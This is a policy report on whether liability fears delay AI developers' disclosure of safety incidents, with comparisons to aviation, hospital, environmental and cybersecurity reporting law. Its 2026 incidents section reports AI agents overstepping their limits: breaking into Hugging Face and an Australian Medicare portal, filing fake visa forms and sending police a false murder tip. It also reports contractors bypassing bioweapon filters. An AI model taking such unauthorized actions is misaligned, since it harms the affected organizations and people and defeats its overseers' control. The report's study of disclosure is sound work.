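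Companies also decide what goes into their own reports. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google said it waited because the release was experimental. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public report on GPT-5. METR said this was because OpenAI had given it sensitive information. This is clear evidence that lawyers can control what an evaluator publishes, but the stated concern was confidentiality rather than lawsuits.

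Anthropic has also published findings that a plaintiff could use. It issued a risk report that corrected an earlier one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new report also described how a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, ran for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. Its decision to publish suggests that fear of liability probably does not govern all its disclosures.

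### The incidents of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records and found more cases in which models had reached outside systems without permission. Many of the dates for a breach of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, come from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these dates into a timeline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports when the company discovered its first three cases. The dates for the later cases come from Philadelphia's police, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and a State Department official, in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants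 Answers* (2026). The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August technical report and press accounts of it.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Government told | Who found it | Reason given for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | No public date for OpenAI; Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI | Hugging Face | None; OpenAI went public on July 21 |
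| OpenAI agent and the Medicare statistics portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | It wanted more facts first |
| Claude models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | No public date; Anthropic began telling the organizations on July 27 | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | None for the three days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 and a fourth case | January | August | No public date | Anthropic, while collecting files for METR | Its first search had missed the records |
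| Claude and 20 visa forms | 19 in August (year unclear), one in May 2026 | Late September | October 8 | Anthropic, in a wider review | It had searched for more serious incidents first |
| Claude and a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | Anthropic, in a wider review | It had searched for more serious incidents first |

The evidence does not support liability as an explanation for any delay by OpenAI in disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced its role publicly a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible, and it had little to gain from waiting because Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI might have contacted American officials before or after its announcement.

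The delay in reporting the Medicare breach is the one most likely to have had a legal cause. OpenAI had a record of the breach by August 12 but took about four more weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the notice to an email address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

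OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organizations, but had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

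That explanation is compatible with legal caution, since a lawyer worried about liability would also want the facts before the company wrote to a foreign government. Such caution is plausible because OpenAI already faced the 15 states' questions about Hugging Face and the FTC's investigation. But OpenAI also published a detailed technical report on Hugging Face on August 26, two weeks before it contacted Services Australia, so it could evidently prepare a difficult disclosure during that time. Australia is now considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

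Other facts suggest liability had a limited effect. OpenAI told the agency about a breach that Kwon agreed might otherwise have gone undiscovered. Its email described what the agent had reached and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A company mainly concerned with avoiding liability could have said nothing. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, though he had good reason to sound cooperative before lawmakers considering new rules.

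Liability is a plausible cause of the four-week delay, but the released documents can't confirm it or rule it out, because they are the Australian government's correspondence and wouldn't include advice from OpenAI's lawyers. Liability is less likely to explain the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach.

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. This doesn't fit the prediction that companies will avoid looking for bad news, but OpenAI began the search only after Hugging Face had made the problem public, when other victims might have found evidence in their own logs. The earlier model of self-reporting predicts that a company has more reason to report an incident when others are more likely to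 discover it.

CNA reported in November that AI companies had often revealed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases after independent researchers found them. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, identified a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents that appeared to be linked to OpenAI. Incidents found by outsiders could provide better evidence of deterrence than voluntary reports, but only if the company already knew about them, which neither article establishes.

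### Anthropic's test incidents and government forms

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found three the next day and began notifying the affected organizations on July 27. The two it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the incidents. The three days between finding the incidents and starting notifications included a weekend, so there was little delay for liability concerns to explain, and this case doesn't show that they deterred disclosure. But Anthropic's account doesn't mention telling any government before it went public.

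Anthropic might also have had earlier warnings. On August 10, a letter released by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked when Anthropic had learned of the incidents and whether anyone had warned it. A follow-up letter from his office complained that the company's response hadn't addressed whether staff at Anthropic or at Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, saw unusual activity before July 23. If someone had noticed and reported it internally, the real delay would be much longer than three days. The lack of an answer isn't evidence that this happened, although a lawyer might well advise a company not to answer.

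Anthropic's experience partly supports Kwon's reason for waiting. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its July account had made overly strong claims about what its models believed, which it blamed on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The same haste had led it to use a search method that missed the January incident. OpenAI could reasonably have feared similar mistakes, and a wrong statement can itself create liability, as the eight states suing OpenAI allege. But a company can tell a victim that a breach occurred without explaining why its model did it, so the need for a full analysis doesn't justify four weeks of silence.

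To investigate further, Anthropic signed an eight-week, extendable agreement with METR that lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR and gives METR access to a wide range of records. Anthropic was therefore willing to share many more details with outsiders while members of Congress were asking questions. METR is a private organization, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would offer CAISI the same access.

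The reports about the visa forms and the police tip came in October. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and called the police nine days later. Fear of liability could directly explain only those nine days.

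That fear would have had a weak basis. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly give police a false report, but that the law applies to "a person". Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at Anthropic knew the tip was false when the model submitted it. This case therefore doesn't support the claim that liability deters disclosure.

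The visa forms raise a more serious legal issue because visa fraud is a federal crime, though it too generally requires someone to act knowingly. The White House's Super Intelligence Force referred to the "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement quoted by Ghaffary. The forms were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic told officials within about two weeks of finding the forms and just over a week after the FTC confirmed its investigation. Legal exposure was plausible, but there is no sign that it delayed the report.

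It is less clear how long Anthropic took to find the forms. The official cited by PJ Media, a conservative outlet, dated 19 of them to August 2025. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model filed the forms "across May and August", which seems to mean 2026. If the official's date is right, Anthropic took more than a year to find most of the forms.

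### What companies and experts say about liability

Some experts believe that liability discourages disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 specialists discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants worried about what would happen to a developer, evaluator or government body that disclosed a way AI could cause harm before anyone had a fix. The paper argues that without legal protection, people "may have strong reasons to suppress information" that would help others prepare.

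This is informed opinion from people who mostly wouldn't save money if developers got legal protection. But researchers who model AI risks need data from companies, so they would benefit from rules that encourage sharing. The paper also treats legal and reputational consequences together, and it discusses scenarios of how harm might occur, not test results for a particular model. It doesn't identify a finding that a company suppressed.

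Hoefer makes a similar argument about incident reports, noting that the details that help engineers prevent another incident are also the ones a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. But a plaintiff can usually obtain those details through discovery.

Policy researchers who interviewed experts in 2024 found several obstacles to reporting dangerous AI capabilities to the U.S. government. Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets or damaging news. No office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports. In some fields, even checking a finding could be a crime. For example, if a model worked out secret information about nuclear weapons, a tester who obtained or passed on the answer might violate the Atomic Energy Act. The researchers did not list private lawsuits as a major barrier.

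The same researchers thought that vague definitions of a dangerous capability could lead a company to report too much, if it feared punishment for leaving something out, or too little, if it doubted that a legal protection covered its finding.

In 2024, developers mostly raised practical objections to outside tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies couldn't meet separate demands in every jurisdiction. Both worked for companies that would bear the cost of the tests, so they had reason to stress the difficulties. But if they wanted fewer obligations, they could also have complained about lawsuits, and neither did in these remarks.

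In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers work voluntarily with the Commerce Department and receive benefits in return, including protection from liability, particularly under state rules on the security of frontier models. The proposal is weak evidence that OpenAI was withholding findings for lack of such protection. The company would gain from it whether or not liability affected what it shared. Seven months earlier, it had also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models without that protection.

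The Trump administration seems to accept that legal fear can discourage reporting, at least of cyberattacks. CNA reported that members of the administration's task force met on November 12 and discussed ways for banks, utilities and other critical businesses to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA didn't mention similar protection for AI developers.

### Other reasons for silence and delay

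In the cases with complete dates, most of the delay came from late detection. It accounted for almost nine-tenths of the delay in the Philadelphia case and up to two-thirds in the Medicare case. Both companies were looking for rare events in enormous archives. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million records of its models' activity, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

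Still, the companies could have looked for the problem sooner. Anthropic acknowledged that better monitoring during its tests would have helped reveal it earlier. Fear of liability may have contributed to this neglect, as one would expect from Wagner's argument about deliberate ignorance. But monitoring also costs money and slows research, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that they avoided it for legal reasons.

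Security is a good reason to withhold some details. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way to make the agency's server run commands without a password. Publishing the method before the agency fixed the flaw would have helped hackers. Anthropic released only one transcript from its first three incidents, saying it needed to protect the affected organizations. It later left victims' names out of its October report, partly because some victims had asked it to. These reasons don't explain a delay in privately warning the owner of a vulnerable system, who needs to know about the flaw to fix it.

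Trade secrets and leaks are more relevant to what developers tell evaluators. A report on how someone defeated a safeguard may reveal how the safeguard works. Either officials or the company can also disclose a finding before the other is ready. In the Australian messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they did. But a brief notice that an agent had entered a government website would have revealed little about OpenAI's technology, so trade secrets are a poor explanation for that delay.

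Unclear reporting channels probably added to the delay in Australia. OpenAI used a public inbox, and Kwon later said that the company should make sure it goes through "all the right channels". The United States had a similar problem, because the White House didn't assign an official to design a process for reporting AI incidents until mid-October. A poor channel can explain why a message takes days to reach the right person, but not why OpenAI waited four weeks to send one.

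A company that plans to sell shares to the public has a commercial reason to postpone bad news. But American securities law makes it liable for leaving important facts out of its offering documents, which gives it a reason to find and disclose problems before the sale. Anthropic had confidentially filed for an offering by mid-June and confirmed on October 26 that it planned to list. It published its October report 17 days before that confirmation. The timing fits the motive to disclose better than the motive to delay, though Anthropic had begun looking for problems in July for other reasons.

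Anthropic warned investors in its offering documents that its public statements on AI regulation could lead to government retaliation, such as investigations, enforcement actions or even visa measures against its staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list many remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. The warning also concerns public advocacy, so it doesn't show that Anthropic hesitates to share test results confidentially with CAISI.

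What happened with Fable 5 gives developers a more direct reason to worry about officials. Anthropic released the model on June 9 after the government tested it. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting Fable and Mythos, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't comply. The government believed that someone could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the bypass revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, but it disabled both models for all users.

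Anthropic learned about that concern from the government, so officials weren't punishing it for reporting a weakness. Still, cooperating with testers before release didn't protect the company from a severe restriction three days later. Another developer might decide to tell officials about every known bypass so that they approve the release with full information, or it might fear that a frank report would prompt the same kind of order. Although the legal exposure in this case is documented, its effect on what developers share is only plausible.

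One documented reason for not sharing models with UK AISI is that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give the institute new models before release. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report doesn't date or explain the original request. While the request stood, a developer that kept a new model from British testers may simply have been doing what its own government wanted.

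UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 by early August, so the request evidently didn't end all British testing. But Mythos 5 was already out by then, and the request covered only access before release. It also didn't clearly apply to written findings. A developer could have followed it and still told the institute about a dangerous capability, though British testers would have had no model to check the claim against.

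Lutnick's order added a legal barrier for Anthropic in particular. It covered exports to every country and transfers to any foreign national, with no stated exception for an allied government's testers. Export-control specialists doubted that the law covers remote access to a model, which is how outside testers often work. But a lawyer at Anthropic would still have had good reason to insist on a license before giving British officials access to Mythos while the order was in force. This risk came from export law, so protection from lawsuits by victims would not have reduced it.

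## What legal protection did to reporting in other industries

AI developers have had little legal protection designed for safety findings, so nobody can compare what they shared before and after getting it. Pilots, hospitals, factories and companies attacked by hackers have had such protection for their own reports, and researchers have measured some of what happened afterward. Some of these protections spare people who report a violation from a penalty, while others only restrict who can see a report or use it in court.

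### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood its approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 and promised leniency to pilots who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before passing reports on. Under the current rule, the FAA waives the fine or suspension for a violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no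 crime or accident, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early years and roughly 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. The penalty waiver can't explain most of that growth, because its terms have changed little since 1979. Airlines began forwarding reports from their own safety programs, and filing became easier. NASA warns that its counts don't show how often a problem occurs, since reporting is voluntary.

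Michal Tamuz's *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) provides better evidence that the waiver matters. She found that reports to NASA rose after the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft that flew too close together. People who thought the computer had recorded their mistake apparently wanted the waiver. This fits the formal model of self-reporting, in which reducing the penalty works best when the authority is likely to find out anyway.

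In 2001, Denmark required aviation staff to report incidents, promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and allowed fines for those who didn't report. The promise didn't cover accidents, sabotage or gross negligence. In the first year, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a serious type of incident, rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

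The Danish figures are striking, but the duty to report and the legal protection began at the same time, so it is unclear which had more effect. There was also no comparison group.

### Hospitals and doctors

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send their analyses of medical errors to outside bodies called patient safety organizations. A patient who sues generally can't obtain these analyses but can still get medical records and anything the hospital produced for another purpose. Congress thus gave hospitals a version of the "self-critical analysis" privilege that courts have usually refused to other companies.

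In 2019 the health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals and found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those considered it valuable. But the survey had no count of reports from before the Patient Safety Act, so it can't show that the Act's legal privilege increased reporting. The Affordable Care Act had also given larger hospitals a separate reason to join.

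An earlier study by the same office suggests that fear of lawsuits wasn't the main obstacle. Its reviewers identified Medicare patients harmed by hospital care in October 2008, shortly before the rules under the 2005 Act took effect. The hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded only 14 percent of these cases. In about six out of ten of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought the event was something they should report. A legal privilege doesn't help with that problem, and AI developers could have the same problem because nobody has settled what counts as a dangerous capability.

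To encourage doctors to speak to patients directly, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology from being used as evidence in a malpractice trial. Most protect only expressions of sympathy, though some also protect admissions of fault. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested whether the laws reduced liability. It compared doctors in states with and without the laws, using eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty.

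Laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence at trial increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery. They had no substantial effect for surgeons. One explanation is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong, and their lawyers can then look for other evidence.

The study's main weakness here is that it counted claims and payments, not apologies. Doctors may have disclosed more errors even though the laws didn't make disclosure safer for them. The result also applies poorly to a confidential report to CAISI, which wouldn't alert a victim unless it leaked. The result is more relevant to public reports, where a rule that only kept the report out of evidence could leave a developer facing more lawsuits than before.

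In 2001, without any new legal protection, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been unreasonable. They continued to defend care they thought was sound. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims from before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and liability costs fell by more than half.

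Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, and the study had no comparison hospitals. Later research in Massachusetts, which did have comparison hospitals, found improvements at some hospitals that adopted similar programs and worse results at none, but no significant change in several other measures. These studies are good evidence that disclosure can cost less than lawyers fear when the organization also offers to pay. The Michigan health system employed its doctors and insured itself, so it kept the savings from disclosure. An AI developer would find this approach harder to apply to the utility finding, because there is no victim to compensate before an attack.

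### Factories that audit themselves

Environmental audits resemble AI safety tests more than pilots' mistakes do, because in both a company deliberately looks for problems. In 1993 Oregon passed the first state law to protect these audits, and more than 20 states followed. Some laws make audit reports privileged, some waive penalties for violations that a company discloses and corrects, and some do both.

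The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege and adopted its own policy in December 1995. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly (now within 21 days) and fixes it, the EPA waives the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

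By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the policy to disclose violations at more than 2,700 facilities. A single company could account for a large share of such a count. The telephone company GTE disclosed about 600 violations at 314 sites. Many were failures to file paperwork on things like the acid in its backup batteries.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the disclosed violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. It found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Disclosed cases were more likely to involve reporting failures and less likely to involve emissions.

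This shows that the number of disclosures was a poor measure of the policy's success. It doesn't prove that companies were hiding their serious violations, since they may have had few or fixed them quietly, and the EPA's inspectors probably concentrated on the worst polluters. Counting AI developers' disclosures could be misleading too, because a developer could send CAISI 50 prompts that make its model swear and withhold the one that helps someone attack a utility.

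*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against it, and also if state law gave it immunity. The data show which facilities disclosed, but not what the others knew. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that state audit laws had led to more auditing or disclosure. The results may differ because the laws varied so much, or because many were only a few years old in 1998.

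### Companies attacked by hackers

Cybersecurity is the closest case to AI. What a company knows about an attack can help others defend themselves and help customers sue the company. Some of the federal agencies that receive this information now also test AI models.

In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to encourage companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and each other. An indicator might be an internet address that hackers used or a method of exploiting a software flaw. Sharing is voluntary, and a company must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

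The Act addresses most of the legal risks of sharing itself. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the public can't obtain shared indicators under FOIA and regulators can't use them in proceedings against the company. Giving indicators to the government doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection. Most appeals courts reject this kind of selective waiver, but Congress allowed it here. Sharing indicators between companies is exempt from antitrust law. A company that shares through a channel designated by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is also protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

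The Act doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the underlying security failure. If hackers steal customers' data, the customers can sue over the weak security that let the hackers in, whatever the company told the government.

The utility developer would therefore get limited help from the Act. The steps for breaking into the control systems might count as a cyber threat indicator, since the definition includes methods of exploiting vulnerabilities. But the developer would lack the Act's protection from lawsuits if it emailed the steps to CAISI, which isn't part of DHS. Even with that protection, the ventilator patient's family could still sue over the decision to release the model. A finding that a model can help grow a virus wouldn't be a cyber threat indicator.

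DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) built a free system for sharing this information, called Automated Indicator Sharing. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Non-federal participants include companies, state and local governments, and foreign partners.

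| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

The Act's protections were in force for all eight years, so they can't explain either the rise or the fall. Participation fell 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general blamed the agency for not doing enough to recruit and keep members. An earlier report by the same office, quoted by The Record, cited the lack of an outreach strategy as one reason for the decline.

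The number of indicators is an even worse measure of companies' willingness to share. It fell sharply in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part over security concerns. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private cybersecurity platform joined and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

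The system may also have lost members because it wasn't useful enough. The inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020 found that shared information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. For the latest review, the office asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied. Those 10 found the system useful, but members who had left or lost interest were probably less likely to answer.

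A fall in participation doesn't prove that companies shared less overall, because they can also share through email, industry groups and other government programs. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. But it mostly assessed how agencies handled information, and it doesn't measure how much information companies withheld.

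The same review suggests that legal fears can persist after a law is passed to remove them. The Justice Department told the auditors that some companies still believed cooperating with law enforcement could have regulatory consequences, and that some thought sharing information might raise antitrust problems, which the Act specifically addresses. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall a criminal prosecution that had used information shared under the Act as evidence. The auditors didn't survey the companies, so these accounts of what companies believed are officials' impressions. If the officials are right, some companies either didn't know about the protections or didn't trust them.

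CNAS is more positive about the Act, arguing that the protections gave companies the confidence to share and that the law "demonstrably strengthened" American defenses. The participation figures don't show this, though it may be true of sharing in general, including between companies.

### Breach lawyers and written reports

While the Act was encouraging companies to share indicators, lawyers were limiting written records of the same attacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

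A company that discovers a breach often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators so that their work is more likely to be privileged. Interviewees said that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defenses, and restricted who inside the company could read the investigators' conclusions. Lawyers also frequently refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police, for fear of waiving privilege. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report at all, partly because of court decisions like the one that forced Capital One to hand over its Mandiant report.

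These interviews are the best evidence from any of these industries that fear of lawsuits changes what companies record and share. The interviewees took part in the decisions they described, and they gave legal reasons for them. But they weren't a random sample, so the interviews can't show how common each practice is. The interviews also don't show whether companies with fewer written reports later suffered more breaches.

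The Act protects a different kind of information, so it didn't prevent these practices. An address that hackers used mostly reveals something about the hackers, while a forensic report may show that the company ignored a warning for six months, which customers can use to prove negligence. A company can therefore share thousands of addresses every day and still forbid its investigators to write a report. The write-up in the utility example is much more like the forensic report, because it describes a flaw in the developer's own product and the staff's doubts about the patch.

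Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose to protect material produced in breach investigations, whether or not a lawyer directs the work. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The proposal would remove the reason to route everything through lawyers, but it would also take evidence away from people harmed by a breach unless the required disclosures were thorough.

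### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). During the lapses, the Act's protections still covered information that companies had already shared, but not new sharing.

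These gaps could have shown how much the protections mattered. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and it covers the whole period without a long-term extension, not only the gaps. The gaps were also short, and companies might have expected Congress to cover them retroactively. Still, his account suggests that legal protection affects the decision to start sharing more than the daily habits of companies that already share.

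The Act was due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to a November summary of a Reuters report in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, won't support a long extension unless it also bars officials from pressuring companies to restrict speech. Congress has extended the Act through short-term funding bills, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another such bill seemed inevitable.

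A lawyer advising an AI developer can't assume that a protection like this will still exist in a year. Its expiration wouldn't expose old reports, but it would make a company hesitate to build a sharing program around the law.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on November 20 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times. GAO added that AI-specific threats are hard to report because the Act predates generative AI. Daniel thought the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

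### Whether protection brings more reports or more serious ones

Waiving a penalty probably increases the number of reports. The Danish figures, the response to the FAA's computers and the effect of state immunity on factories all support this, though none of them completely isolates the effect of the waiver. The evidence is much weaker for rules that only restrict how others can use a report. Nobody has shown that the 2005 medical privilege or the 2015 cybersecurity Act increased reporting, though reporting might have been even lower without them.

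Legal protection has done less to increase reporting of the most serious findings. Denmark recorded more of them, but they were a small share of the new reports. One reason is that lawmakers deliberately exclude the worst cases. The FAA's waiver doesn't cover accidents, and the EPA's policy doesn't cover serious harm. Minor violations are also easier to confess, because the company gives up little and gains a reputation for honesty.

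CAISI has no fines to waive, so it can offer only confidentiality on its own, the kind of protection with the weakest record.

### How far AI resembles these industries

The small number of AI developers is a serious problem for an anonymous AI database modeled on NASA's, which Trout and colleagues recommend. CAISI has announced agreements with only five developers, while the FAA licenses hundreds of thousands of pilots. NASA can make a report anonymous by removing a name and a flight number. If CAISI described an unreleased model that could attack a utility, people in the industry might quickly guess which developer built it.

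Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a protection works. If five developers shared 20 serious findings in the year before a new law took effect and 26 in the year after, chance alone could easily explain the increase. A single developer could also dominate the total, as one platform did in the cybersecurity figures, so researchers would need to track each developer separately.

The lesson from aviation probably applies less well to AI because developers have more to lose. A pilot who reports an error avoids a suspension of perhaps a few months, while a frontier developer may fear a delayed release, a government ban or claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars. None of the programs described above offered protection against losses that large, and the one group known to face large claims, companies with data breaches, responded by writing less down.

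Repeated dealings with the same evaluator are more promising. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that facilities that disclosed hazardous-waste violations to the EPA were less likely to be inspected later, though the benefit was smaller for facilities that already had good records. An AI developer that returns to CAISI with every new model could also earn trust. CAISI has no inspections to cut back, but it could offer faster tests or better advice. The decline of the indicator-sharing system suggests that companies may gradually stop participating if they get too little in return.

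AI findings also differ from accidents because developers often discover them through tests they designed. Radar can record two planes coming too close, but there is no record of what a test would have found if the developer never ran it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can also influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that involve nonpublic information, and whether the results are published. A waiver for reported findings could therefore lead developers to report many results from easy tests without running the hard ones.

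Researchers also lack a baseline for AI. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that public incident databases recorded only tangible harms from released systems and left out vulnerabilities and near misses. CAISI could start to build a baseline by copying the method Pfaff and Sanchirico used for factories. Its testers would record the flaws they found in a model before reading the developer's own list, then compare how serious the two sets were. If the testers kept finding dangerous flaws while the developer reported only trivial ones, CAISI would have reason to suspect that the developer was withholding its worst results or not looking for dangerous flaws.

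## Legal protection and reporting duties for AI developers

CAISI can offer developers little more than confidentiality, but legislatures and enforcement agencies can limit the legal consequences of reporting a flaw or penalize developers that fail to report one. California and the European Union already require some reports, and New York will do so from January 2027. Most protections for developers that report flaws are still only proposals.

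### What a safe harbor can remove

People use the term "safe harbor" for quite different legal protections. Suppose the developer in the utility example gives CAISI its write-up and releases the model on schedule, and the ventilator patient's family later sues. The type of protection determines what the family can prove and whether proving it helps their case.

The weakest protection is a promise to keep a developer's report from the public. Federal law probably already does this for reports that CAISI receives under a confidentiality clause. A family suing the developer couldn't get CAISI's copy through a records request, but it could still get the report from the developer in discovery and show it to the jury.

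A law could also bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. If the bar applied only at trial, the family's lawyers could read the report beforehand and use it to decide which engineers to question. If it also applied in discovery, they would never see the report. Either way, they could still obtain the internal write-up, because the staff wrote it to get the flaw fixed. With it, they could prove that the staff knew about the flaw and doubted the patch. But they couldn't use the formal report to show that senior managers knew, which would make punitive damages harder to win.

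Such a bar should apply to both sides. Otherwise the developer could tell the jury that it had consulted government experts, while the family couldn't show that the developer released the model before those experts had finished.

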